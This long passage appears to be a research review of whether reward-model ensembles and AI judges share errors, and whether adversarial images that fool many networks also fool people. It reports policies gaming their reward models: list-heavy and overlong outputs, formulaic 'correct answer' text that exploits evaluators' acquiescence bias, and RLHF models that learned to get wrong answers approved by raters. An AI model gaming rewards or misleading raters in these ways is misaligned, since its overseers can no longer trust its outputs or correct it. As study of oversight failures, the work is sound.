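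Pretrain ensembles therefore did better than finetune ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary outscored one from the starting model. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and ensemble scores averaged, this win rate was 85.3% for single models, 87.3% for finetune ensembles and 90% for pretrain ensembles. On the assistant task, with 32 replies to choose from, the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, so most of the benefit there came from using five models of either kind instead of one. The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences, so it may have missed shared errors. Pretrain ensembles also did better on summaries when judged by PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on the assistant task.

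Reinforcement learning widened the gap. On the assistant task, with the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, single models scored −0.35, the finetune ensemble just above zero, and the pretrain ensemble 1.22. Doubling the penalty raised the pretrain ensemble's score to 1.75, so it too had been overoptimized under the weaker penalty, though less than the others.

### Five exploits that passed the ensemble

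Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies had drifted far from both the starting model and the training data. They found five, using pretrain ensembles that averaged the scores of 770-million-parameter models. For the first three, they could check whether raters had favoured the same feature.

| Exploit | Change during training | In the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers in list form | rise to about half of all answers | about 8% of preferred and 8% of rejected answers |
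| Long Reddit summaries | length doubles | preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Copying from the Reddit post | overlap with the post doubles | preferred summaries copy slightly more |
| Short news summaries | length falls quickly | no preference data |
| News summaries without numbers | share of numbers falls quickly | no preference data |

The lists are the best evidence of shared model error. Lists were no more common among the answers raters preferred than among those they rejected, so the reward models seem to have acquired their preference for lists elsewhere. This is not certain, because equal overall rates can hide a preference. Raters may have liked lists for some questions and disliked them for others, or lists may have appeared more often in answers that were worse for other reasons. The five ensemble members may also not have fully shared the preference. Policies trained separately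 on three of them also reached about 50% lists, but we don't know how strongly the other two rewarded lists. Because the ensemble averaged its members' scores, it could reward lists even if not all five did.

Length and copying are different because the raters favored them too. The reward models learned the direction of the preference correctly, then applied it far beyond the examples. It is unclear whether the raters' preference was an error, since a slightly longer summary may contain more of the post. If raters would dislike a summary twice the usual length, the excess is an error shared by the reward models that grew from a real preference. If raters would like it for its length alone, their error has carried over into the ensemble, as the argument from transfer attacks predicts. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody asked raters about the final summaries.

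The news summaries fit neither category. Their reward models learned from examples labelled for whether one statement follows from another, not from raters' preferences between summaries. A short summary with no numbers is less likely to contradict its article, so the models may have judged consistency correctly. If so, the fault was in rewarding consistency alone. Ensembles gave only small improvements on this task, and pretrain ensembles did little better than finetune ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every model had learned the same simple strategy of writing very little.

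Of the three exploits that can be compared with raters' choices, one has no visible support from raters and two exaggerate a slight preference. None is a clear case of an ensemble accurately learning a mistake that raters make. However, five exploits picked out by hand are too few to estimate proportions, and the researchers looked for conspicuous changes, so responses that mislead raters subtly would have been harder to notice.

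### Why members extrapolate alike

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the exploits to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Near that data, members often disagree when the right answer is uncertain, which is a useful warning. Optimization can move the policy into regions where no training example constrains the members, and there they may all extrapolate the same trend.

Suppose raters have compared summaries of 20 to 40 words and mostly preferred the longer ones, but would find an 80-word summary tedious. Five reward models learn to add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points per word. An 80-word summary then scores between 3.2 and 4.8 points higher than a 40-word one. The models disagree more about the 80-word summary, but the mean gain of 4.0 points is much larger than the standard deviation of the gains, which is about 0.57. The minimum score rises by 3.2 points and the mean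 minus the standard deviation by 3.4, so a developer who uses either as a cautious reward still favors the summary that raters would dislike. Real reward models aren't this linear, but the example shows that disagreement can grow during optimization without becoming large enough to stop it.

An experiment with checkable answers found something similar when the evaluators came from different developers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems without showing it the answers. They asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" about each solution, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigned to "Yes". At first the model was its own evaluator, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained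 on the true answers.

When the researchers trained for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic text with little connection to the problem, such as repeating the final answer or declaring that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, a survey research term for the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes.

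They then used four evaluators: the model itself and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities for "Yes". This rule is fairly cautious, because the logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero, so a high score from one evaluator cannot make up for low scores from the others. An evaluator that gives "Yes" a probability of 100% adds nothing to the average, while one that gives it 1% lowers the average by about 1.15 points.

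The reward curve became smoother with four evaluators, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again found empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. The evaluators had not been trained on the same task labels, so shared preference data cannot explain the result. The most likely cause is something that language models learn in pretraining, perhaps because confident statements in ordinary text are usually followed by agreement. No human raters saw the solutions. A person who checked the arithmetic would probably have rejected them, but one who only skimmed for a confident conclusion might not have.

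### Nine judges worth about two votes

Developers also use general language models as judges, asking them whether an answer is right or which of two answers is better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent such judges are. Nine models from seven companies classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

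Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28 to 36% of the 1,000 pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the effective size of the ensemble 2.18 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with about 0.04 expected if they had erred independently at the same rates. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong label. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%, whereas in a simulation of independent judges it was right about 94% of the time.

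Extra judges added little, since an average panel of five was already worth 1.96 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.46, and lowered the effective number of independent votes to 1.94. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, which is closer to a reward model's work, the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes.

People also tend to err on the same items, but much less than the models do. Kohli drew ten labels for each pair at random from the 100 and estimated that ten such annotators were worth 5.79 independent ones. On two further datasets, ten annotators were worth 4.78 and 4.03, while the nine judges were worth 2.35 and 2.48. These figures imply an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between annotators' errors, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between judges' errors.

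The human figure is probably too high, though, because the annotators' own majority defined the correct answer. If 90 of 100 people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading is counted as correct and the ten who read it properly are counted as wrong. The calculation therefore leaves out mistakes that nearly everyone makes, which matter most for rater error.

The 51 pairs that every judge got wrong show that models can share errors widely, but not whether those errors also mislead people. An answer counted as wrong only if it differed from what most annotators said, so the method excludes any error that most people share. On pairs that divided the annotators, a sizeable minority may have agreed with the judges.

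### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Two judges can both be wrong in different ways, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

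Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and measured each model's errors by subtracting human ratings from its ratings. This comes closer to measuring shared error in reward models, because the models rated on a scale and were compared with human judgment. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65.

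Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings rather than the models. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the ratings used as the standard looks exactly like an error that all judges share. If a human rater marks a résumé too low, every model appears to have marked it too high. For example, if each model's true error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between models' errors is 0.5, their covariance is also 0.5. Noise with a variance of 0.5 in the human ratings adds 0.5 to both the variance and the covariance, so the measured correlation is (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

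A second standard can correct for this if its noise is independent of the first. The auditor measures one model's error against the first standard and another model's error against the second, so the covariance between the two errors contains no noise from either standard. Good standards are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had held out as possible standards. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to contradict each other. The researchers' estimate that four reward models count as about 1.5 also used a held-out model as the standard, and could be too low for this reason.

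Similar mistakes also affect which answers a judge approves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term adjusts for the models' accuracy, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. The agreement terms use the probabilities the models assign to each option, so two models that make different mistakes count as disagreeing.

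Nine AI judges then marked free-text answers as correct or incorrect without seeing the solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. One Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of a larger Llama model's. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, at 51% against 41%.

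When a policy and its reward models come from related language models, a false answer that the policy is likely to give is also more likely to score well with the reward models. Even an ensemble of different reward models may fail to penalize the answer if they are all more like the policy than like a well-informed person.

### Pairs of models and whole ensembles

The average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often the whole ensemble fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* proves this for any group of three or more models. In the small example in the table, models A, B and C answer two different sets of four questions.

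| Question | First set: models that fail | Second set: models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both sets of four questions, each of the three models fails on two questions, and each pair fails together on one. All the pairwise correlations are zero, so the formula for the effective number of members gives three for both sets. But all three models fail together on one question in the first set and on none in the second.

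The paper also describes how a low correlation can conceal a large shared failure. Suppose 5% of bad responses have a feature that every reward model overrates, and each model independently overrates 20% of the rest. Then

share that all m members overrate = 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.20^m

A single model overrates 24% of the bad responses. If five models did so independently, only 0.08% of the bad responses would be overrated by all five. The share is instead 5.03%, and it would still be 5% with fifty models. This happens even though the correlation between two models is only about 0.17, which makes five models equivalent to about three independent ones.

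Measurements on 67 language models from 21 providers suggest that real models have some such common failures. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a calculation using every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. A similar calculation using the average correlation necessarily matched the observed rate for two models, but for all 67 it was too low by a factor of about 2.5. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8%. The excess is also far smaller than the thirtyfold gap that simpler calculations suggest. The paper attributes this difference to the simpler calculations' use of the wrong kind of correlation.

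If a developer rewards only responses that every reward model in an ensemble approves, the rate at which all the models overrate the same response matters more than the correlation between pairs of models. A small ensemble with moderate pairwise correlation may be nearly as safe as one with independent members, or it may let through one exploit in twenty. An auditor has to count the joint failures to find out which is true.

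### Where shared errors come from

A common base model is the best-documented source of shared mistakes, because Eisenstein and colleagues changed only the pretraining seed. 13% of the gain showed up when scored by models from the same pretraining run but not by models from other runs, so that part can only have come from the shared run. Gleave and Irving had earlier reported negative results with ensembles of reward models and suggested that the members' shared base model was the reason.

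The five separate T5 pretraining runs all sampled the same web collection, so any habit learned from this text will probably appear in every member. The shared text could explain the lists, which the preference data did not favour, although nobody has tested this. A member pretrained on another collection might help test it, but most large language models learn from overlapping parts of the web.

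The third source of shared error is the preference data, which can pass the raters' biases to the models. All 25 reward models for a task learned from the same comparisons, so all could pick up the raters' slight preference for longer summaries. Training each member on a different part of the data removes some of the errors that come from particular comparisons, but not a preference that runs through the whole dataset. In an experiment that Eisenstein and colleagues describe, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset and used only one to train a policy. The policy's scores also rose under the second model, but the two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap may understate how much the policy exploited the first model's errors, because both reward models started from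 base models pretrained on the same data.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture share only somewhat more mistakes than unrelated models. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found about 40% agreement on wrong answers between unrelated models. Having the same developer raised this by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6 points. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most similar pairs each joined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

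More accurate models also make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this in all three of their datasets, after controlling for developer and, where they knew it, architecture. Goel and colleagues report the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so the ones they still miss may be those that are hard for any system trained on similar text. Faulty answer keys may also contribute, because accurate models that give the same right answer are all marked wrong. If the trend is real, better reward models will make fewer mistakes, but an ensemble will remove a smaller share of them.

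### From fixed questions to optimized responses

Most of these measurements use fixed questions that were not chosen to fool the models. Training pushes a policy toward outputs that score highly, and the models may make the same mistakes more or less often on those outputs than on the fixed questions.

There are good reasons to expect more shared error under optimization than the average correlation suggests. That average describes typical items, while optimization selects for the rare responses that every member of the ensemble overrates. Rentschler and Roberts saw no sign of a problem while accuracy was climbing past 90%, and the evaluators' shared weakness appeared only after much longer training.

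The form of a question can also hide shared failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports a test on 79 graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice form, at least one model was almost always right. Without the options, all the models failed the same ten questions (12.7%). With four options and dozens of models, some model will often guess correctly. Lucky guesses are even easier when comparing two responses, so such tests could miss weaknesses that a policy writing freely would find. Part of the increase in shared failures came from the questions being harder without options, since average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A panel of five language models also marked the free answers, which may have introduced shared errors. Finally, models that all fail an open question may give different wrong answers, whereas an exploit works only if all members of an ensemble overrate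 the same response.

Other evidence suggests that reward models share fewer mistakes on optimized outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post at intervals during reinforcement learning and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Reward models that agree on ordinary summaries can thus disagree on optimized ones, so an ensemble can cancel more errors than a test on ordinary text would suggest.

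The reward models in an ensemble can still share the main exploit even as their rank correlation falls. All five summaries came from the same policy, so if it has learned to write at double length, they are all long. The reward models can then disagree about which of the five is best while all scoring them far above the shorter summaries from the start of training. Comparing early and late summaries would reveal this shared preference, which ranking only late summaries mostly hides.

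Testing a trained policy's exploits on a held-out reward model would directly measure how far the models share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues have published their 15 pretrained models, so other researchers could run this test without repeating the pretraining, which is the step that takes the most compute.

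## Whether images that fool many models also fool people

Models evidently share many mistakes. Under Premise 3 of the argument from transfer attacks, people are one more unseen judge of the same kind, so they would share those mistakes too. Vision researchers can test this more directly than anyone who works with text, because they can show people the same altered photographs that fool classifiers.

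### Ten networks and a very short look

An image that fools several classifiers is more likely to fool another. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) asked whether such an image can also fool a person. They altered photographs from three pairs of categories (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbages) so that ten convolutional networks would mistake each photograph for the other category in its pair.

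People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so a network may react to fine detail that a person can't see. The researchers therefore gave the networks an initial layer that imitates the retina. It blurs the image more towards its edges, based on measurements of macaque eyesight. For the main test, they kept only the altered photographs that fooled all ten networks, much as a cautious developer keeps only the responses that every reward model scores highly.

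The attack changed pixels by up to 32 levels on the 0–255 scale. People could notice this on a screen, but the researchers judged it too small to change what an unhurried viewer would call the animal or vegetable. The images fooled two networks that had not been used to make them 57 to 89% of the time. One of these networks had been trained to resist such attacks.

Thirty-eight people then looked at the images. Each image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a mask of ten random high-contrast patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. The subjects had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The short exposure gives the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which these networks lack. It also causes some mistakes on ordinary photographs, which makes a small extra effect measurable.

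Subjects saw some photographs clean, some with the adversarial change, and some with that change flipped upside down before it was added. The flipped change has the same strength and texture as the original, but it no longer lines up with the picture, and it fooled the two held-out networks at most 1.5% of the time. If people do worse with the adversarial change than with the flipped one, lower image quality is unlikely to be the only reason.

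| Photographs | Success against the two held-out networks | Subjects less accurate than on clean images | Subjects less accurate than on flipped ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 87% and 89% | 29 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Spiders and snakes | 85% and 87% | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli and cabbages | 57% and 74% | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

Most subjects did worse with the adversarial change. The difference from the flipped images was very unlikely to be due to chance for the pets and the vegetables, and borderline for the spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). The vegetable images fooled the held-out networks least often but had one of the clearer effects on people, so success against held-out networks did not predict success against people across these three groups.

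In another condition, both answers were wrong. For example, subjects might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" (the target) and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the alteration had no effect, they would pick the target half the time. They picked it significantly more often in all three groups, which shows that the alteration pushed them towards a particular answer rather than just confusing them. The bias was significant among their quicker answers but not among the slowest third.

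Elsayed and colleagues show the size of these effects only in plots. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives a numerical estimate. Its first experiment appears to use the same data, since it has the same number of subjects in groups of the same sizes. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the adversarial change than with the flipped one. The effect is real, but far smaller than on the held-out networks.

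### What the short exposure and the ten networks contributed

Elsayed and colleagues say that their images generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog test without a time limit on 50 people, who made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the control images. The adversarial images therefore still had some effect, but the changes were so large that they may have covered parts of the animal that people needed to see.

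The experiment also doesn't show whether using ten networks mattered. The only evidence comes from one photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. The researchers altered it using between one and ten networks, and with fewer networks the result looked less like a dog. No subject saw this photograph. The researchers say only that they suspect ensembling is important.

Even the weak claim about reward models depends on this comparison between many members and one. The equivalent test with images would compare people's responses to images built to fool ten networks and images built to fool one. Elsayed and colleagues showed people only the first kind, so they established that images that fool many networks can influence people, but not that these images do so more than other adversarial images.

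### Smaller changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether altered images influence people who can take their time. They showed each subject two altered versions of the same photograph side by side until the subject chose one. Both might show an omelette, for example, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and subjects had to say which looked more like a cat. In other blocks of trials, they had to say which looked more like a truck. If people simply preferred the less distorted version, they would choose it whichever question they were asked.

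The images were built with an ensemble of networks, and the changes were limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. In the experiment with two competing targets, 389 people agreed with the networks on about 55 to 57% of choices, against 50% by chance. The bias grew with the size of the change, but even changes of 2 levels had a reliable effect. At that size, people chose the networks' answer 52% of the time, while a network not used to build the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

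These people did not mistake the omelette for a cat either. In a separate check, subjects who classified single altered images made few errors, even when the changes reached 16 levels. People leaned slightly toward the networks' mistaken answer, but only when the question forced them to ignore what the picture obviously showed.

Across three experiments, an image's effect on an unseen network correlated only weakly with its effect on people, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.29. Correlations this low count against the strong claim, which requires the two rankings to match exactly. Some of the weakness must come from noise, because an effect of a few percentage points is hard to measure for a single image.

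Subjects also judged that images built on a vision transformer looked more like the target than images built on a convolutional network. The transformer's changes tended to follow edges in the photograph, and people preferred images in which the changes had stronger edges. Both networks had trained on the same data and were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how far people share a network's mistakes.

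### A single network with different training

Different training can matter much more. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared four versions of the network ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training, in which the developer alters the training images to fool the network and teaches it to give the right label anyway. Adversarial training makes the network harder to fool with changes that leave the object looking the same.

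The researchers limited the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes could be at most 30. This corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale, though the attack could concentrate the change in part of the picture. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure. Random noise within the limit hardly affects what people see.

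They showed the altered images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. Changes built on the ordinary network had almost no effect. With changes built on the best of the adversarially trained networks, about 90% of the answers did not name the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The results were largely the same at other viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect does not depend on a very brief look.

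Gaziv and colleagues built each image using a single network, so an image can have a large effect on people without being selected to fool many networks. The effect seems to depend on whether the network relies on features that people also rely on. Adversarial training appears to encourage this up to a point, but images from the network with the strongest adversarial training affected people less than images from the one with a moderate amount.

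The number of networks can still matter. An ensemble of ordinary networks may cancel some of the features that only one network uses, which would bring it closer to what a single robust network has learned. That would fit the example of the cat. But if all the members share a feature that people ignore, adding more members of the same kind will not cancel it.

### Agreement among networks and agreement with people

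In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told subjects that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network had confidently classified as familiar objects, such as a yellow blob labeled a bagel. When subjects chose between the network's label and one taken from another picture, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they chose from 48 labels, about nine in ten subjects did better than chance.

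Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture is that an attack will tend to produce images that people think resemble the target if the noise is visible, the attack is robust and transfers well, and the system under attack recognizes ordinary images about as well as people do. This is close to the claim that errors shared by models are the ones that affect people, but it concerns resemblance rather than deception.

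Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's results and found much less agreement between people and the network than the headline figures suggest. Zhou and Firestone had counted how many subjects did better than chance. In the test with 48 pictures and 48 labels, a subject who matched the network on two pictures was counted. By this method, 45% of blindfolded subjects would appear to agree with the network. The average subject matched it on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 subjects matched it on half.

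The choice of wrong answers also affected how often people chose the network's label. One picture that the network labeled a volcano showed a glowing orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy guess against random alternatives, but it is much harder to pick from a list that also includes "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". In a test with ten such pictures and four labels each, subjects chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were similar. Guessing would give 25%. The network was more than 99% confident with all 1,000 of its labels available.

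Dujmović and colleagues ran a test that bears directly on premise 3. They chose 20 pictures that fooled at least nine of ten networks, with high confidence and high agreement on the label, to see whether people would agree with the networks more often. People agreed with the networks about as often as they had on the earlier pictures, on which the networks agreed less with one another. Their agreement was again above chance when the alternative labels were random, but it was below chance when the alternatives were similar. The researchers estimate that two randomly chosen networks would agree on such a picture more than 90% of the time, and a network and a person about 10% of the time.

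This counts against the idea that wider agreement among networks brings their mistakes closer to people's, but not decisively. The researchers chose the similar alternatives because they matched visible features of each picture, which was bound to draw people away from the networks' label. The two sets of pictures also differed in ways other than how far the networks agreed. And the pictures were patterns with no real object in them, so people had no correct answer to be pushed away from. Still, this comparison tested people, which the example of the cat photograph did not.

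Zhou and Firestone's own data raise a similar difficulty for the knowable noise conjecture. One of their experiments used computer models of objects, such as an orange with a strange surface, that fooled a network from several angles and distances. These were among the most robust attacks they tested, but the average subject picked the network's label only about 60% of the time, where chance was 50%. For the much less robust patterns in the first experiment, the figure was 74%. The objects and alternatives also differed between the experiments, so the comparison shows only that robustness isn't the main thing that makes a network's mistake easy for people to guess.

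### Do more substitutes make the changes more meaningful?

In their scaling study, Liu and colleagues report that adversarial changes look more like the target object as the number of substitute models grows. They also built images on all 64 classifiers with a pixel limit of 64/255, eight times the limit in their main experiments, and point out fur in the changes for cats, tyres for cars, cargo for ships, antlers for deer and feathers for birds. They take this as a sign that a larger ensemble steers the search towards features that classifiers share and away from solutions that suit only a few.

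Their explanation is plausible and fits the logarithmic rise in transfer between models, but the evidence consists of pictures that the researchers chose and interpreted themselves. They knew which object to look for, and Dujmović and colleagues' results show how much easier it is to see a volcano when someone has suggested one. In a proper test, people who did not know the target would name what they see in images made using one, four, 16 and 64 substitute models, with the same pixel limit and search method throughout.

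Changes that look meaningful can also give a false impression of how a classifier works. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defence that combines predictions from several resolutions of an image and several layers of a network. Attacks on it produced changes that resembled the target class, which suggested that the classifier now classified images more as people do. Later that year, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) disputed the defence's robustness. The defence had made useful gradients hard for ordinary attacks to find, and attacks adapted to it succeeded far more often. The earlier attacks had produced meaningful-looking changes partly because the defence kept them from finding other kinds.

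### Fooling a person or changing the picture

Liu and colleagues remark that as the pixel limit rises, the attack turns into a way of generating images. This is a problem for all the experiments in which people change their answer. If someone alters a photograph of a cat until people call it a dog, those people may not be mistaken, because the photograph may have become a picture of a dog.

Elsayed and colleagues answer this objection by assuming that an altered photograph keeps its original category as long as people without a time limit would still name that category. A subject who sees a dog during a 63-millisecond look is therefore wrong if the same subject would name something else after a longer look. This standard cannot show that people with unlimited time are wrong, because their answers define the correct category. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that trying to fool such people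 would require a better standard than human labels.

Gaziv and colleagues count any answer that differs from the original photograph's category as an error. Their figure of 90% therefore measures how often the change altered what people saw, and some of those people may have described the new picture correctly. In another test, the researchers started from random noise instead of a photograph, and people chose the target animal from nine options 70% of the time. Noise has no true category, so these answers were not errors. The network-guided search had produced images that looked enough like the animal for people to choose it.

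Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one. Classifiers cannot express this difference because they must choose a label, and forced-choice experiments impose the same limit on people. Someone who picks the more cat-like of two omelettes has noticed a resemblance but hasn't mistaken either omelette for a cat.

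Whether a person has been fooled also depends on what the picture is for. Suppose a photograph of a cat has been altered to look like a dog. If the photograph is evidence of which animal was in a garden last night, anyone who concludes that it was a dog is wrong. Someone who says "dog" when the same picture illustrates the letter D in a children's book has not been fooled, because there the picture only has to look like a dog.

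A poor standard for the correct answer can determine an experiment's result in advance. If people's own answer defines what the picture shows, they can never be wrong, just as rater error is zero by construction when a gold model stands in for the raters. If the original label always counts as correct, every changed answer counts as an error, even when the picture has changed completely. To measure whether people are fooled, an experimenter needs a standard that doesn't depend on the people being tested and that still applies after the picture is altered.

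The same question arises when raters prefer a response that a policy has learned to write, but the response has no original label to check it against. If the task is to write a soothing bedtime story and parents find the story soothing, the response may have done all that the task requires. But if the task is to say whether 221 is prime, a response that says it is prime is wrong, however convincing raters find it. Elsayed and colleagues make the same point with prime numbers, since arithmetic determines the right answer and hurried people are probably bad at guessing it.

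Many responses mix matters of preference with matters of fact. A medical answer can have a reassuring tone, which patients are entitled to judge for themselves, but recommend the wrong dose. A single overall rating doesn't show whether raters were responding to the tone or the dose. An experimenter can separate them by checking the dose against a reference and asking raters to judge only the tone.

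The choice of standard also changes how much deception an experiment finds. Suppose hurried raters approve 80 of 100 solutions to programming problems. Careful raters approve 65 of those 80, and only 50 pass a thorough set of tests, all of them among the 65. The hurried raters then wrongly approved 15 solutions by the careful raters' standard, but 30 by the tests. The careful raters had also approved half of those 30.

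## Whether text that satisfies many reward models misleads raters

To test this directly on text, researchers would train some policies against one reward model and others against several, have people rate the outputs, and check correctness independently of the raters. They would need both kinds of policy to measure the ensemble's effect, and both the ratings and the correctness check to tell whether people were misled.

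No published study seems to combine all three. The nearest, *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), trained one image generator on the combined scores of two reward models and others on each reward model alone. Three people then compared the pictures in 60 sets of four. With one training method, they judged the ensemble's pictures a better match for their descriptions about twice as often as a worse one. With reinforcement learning, the match improved even more, but the pictures looked worse.

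Besides using an ensemble, the researchers adjusted each score by checking whether the picture scored nearly as well for a similar but wrong description, such as "three dogs" instead of "two dogs". On pictures that people had labelled good or bad, the better reward model alone ranked a good picture above a bad one 76.4% of the time. The adjustment raised this to 78.0%, and adding the second reward model raised it to 82.2%. This suggests that the ensemble mattered, but nobody rated pictures from a generator trained on the ensemble without the adjustment. The researchers also used raters' opinions to decide whether a picture matched its prompt, although for a prompt like "three deer" they could have counted the deer.

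Other studies leave out a different part. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues compared one reward model with several but had other models judge the results. Afrin and Shihab and Rentschler and Roberts used mathematics problems with known answers but asked no raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had both raters and known answers, but no ensemble of reward models. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

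| Study | One model compared with several | Human ratings of the results | Independent check of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Afrin and Shihab | yes | no | yes |
| Rentschler and Roberts | yes | no | yes |
| Kim, Jeong and colleagues | yes, with another change | yes | no |
| Wen and colleagues | no | yes | yes |

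The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best available evidence that optimization can produce text that misleads people, but it can't show whether an ensemble makes this more or less likely. Studies of raters' biases are weaker evidence because they show only that the labels are biased, not that a policy has exploited the bias.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a language model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined the right answer. In the second, another model of that size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests.

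The researchers trained policies with PPO against three rewards. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how raters check programs. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so a program earned one point if it passed the two easiest tests and zero otherwise.

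Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
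|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

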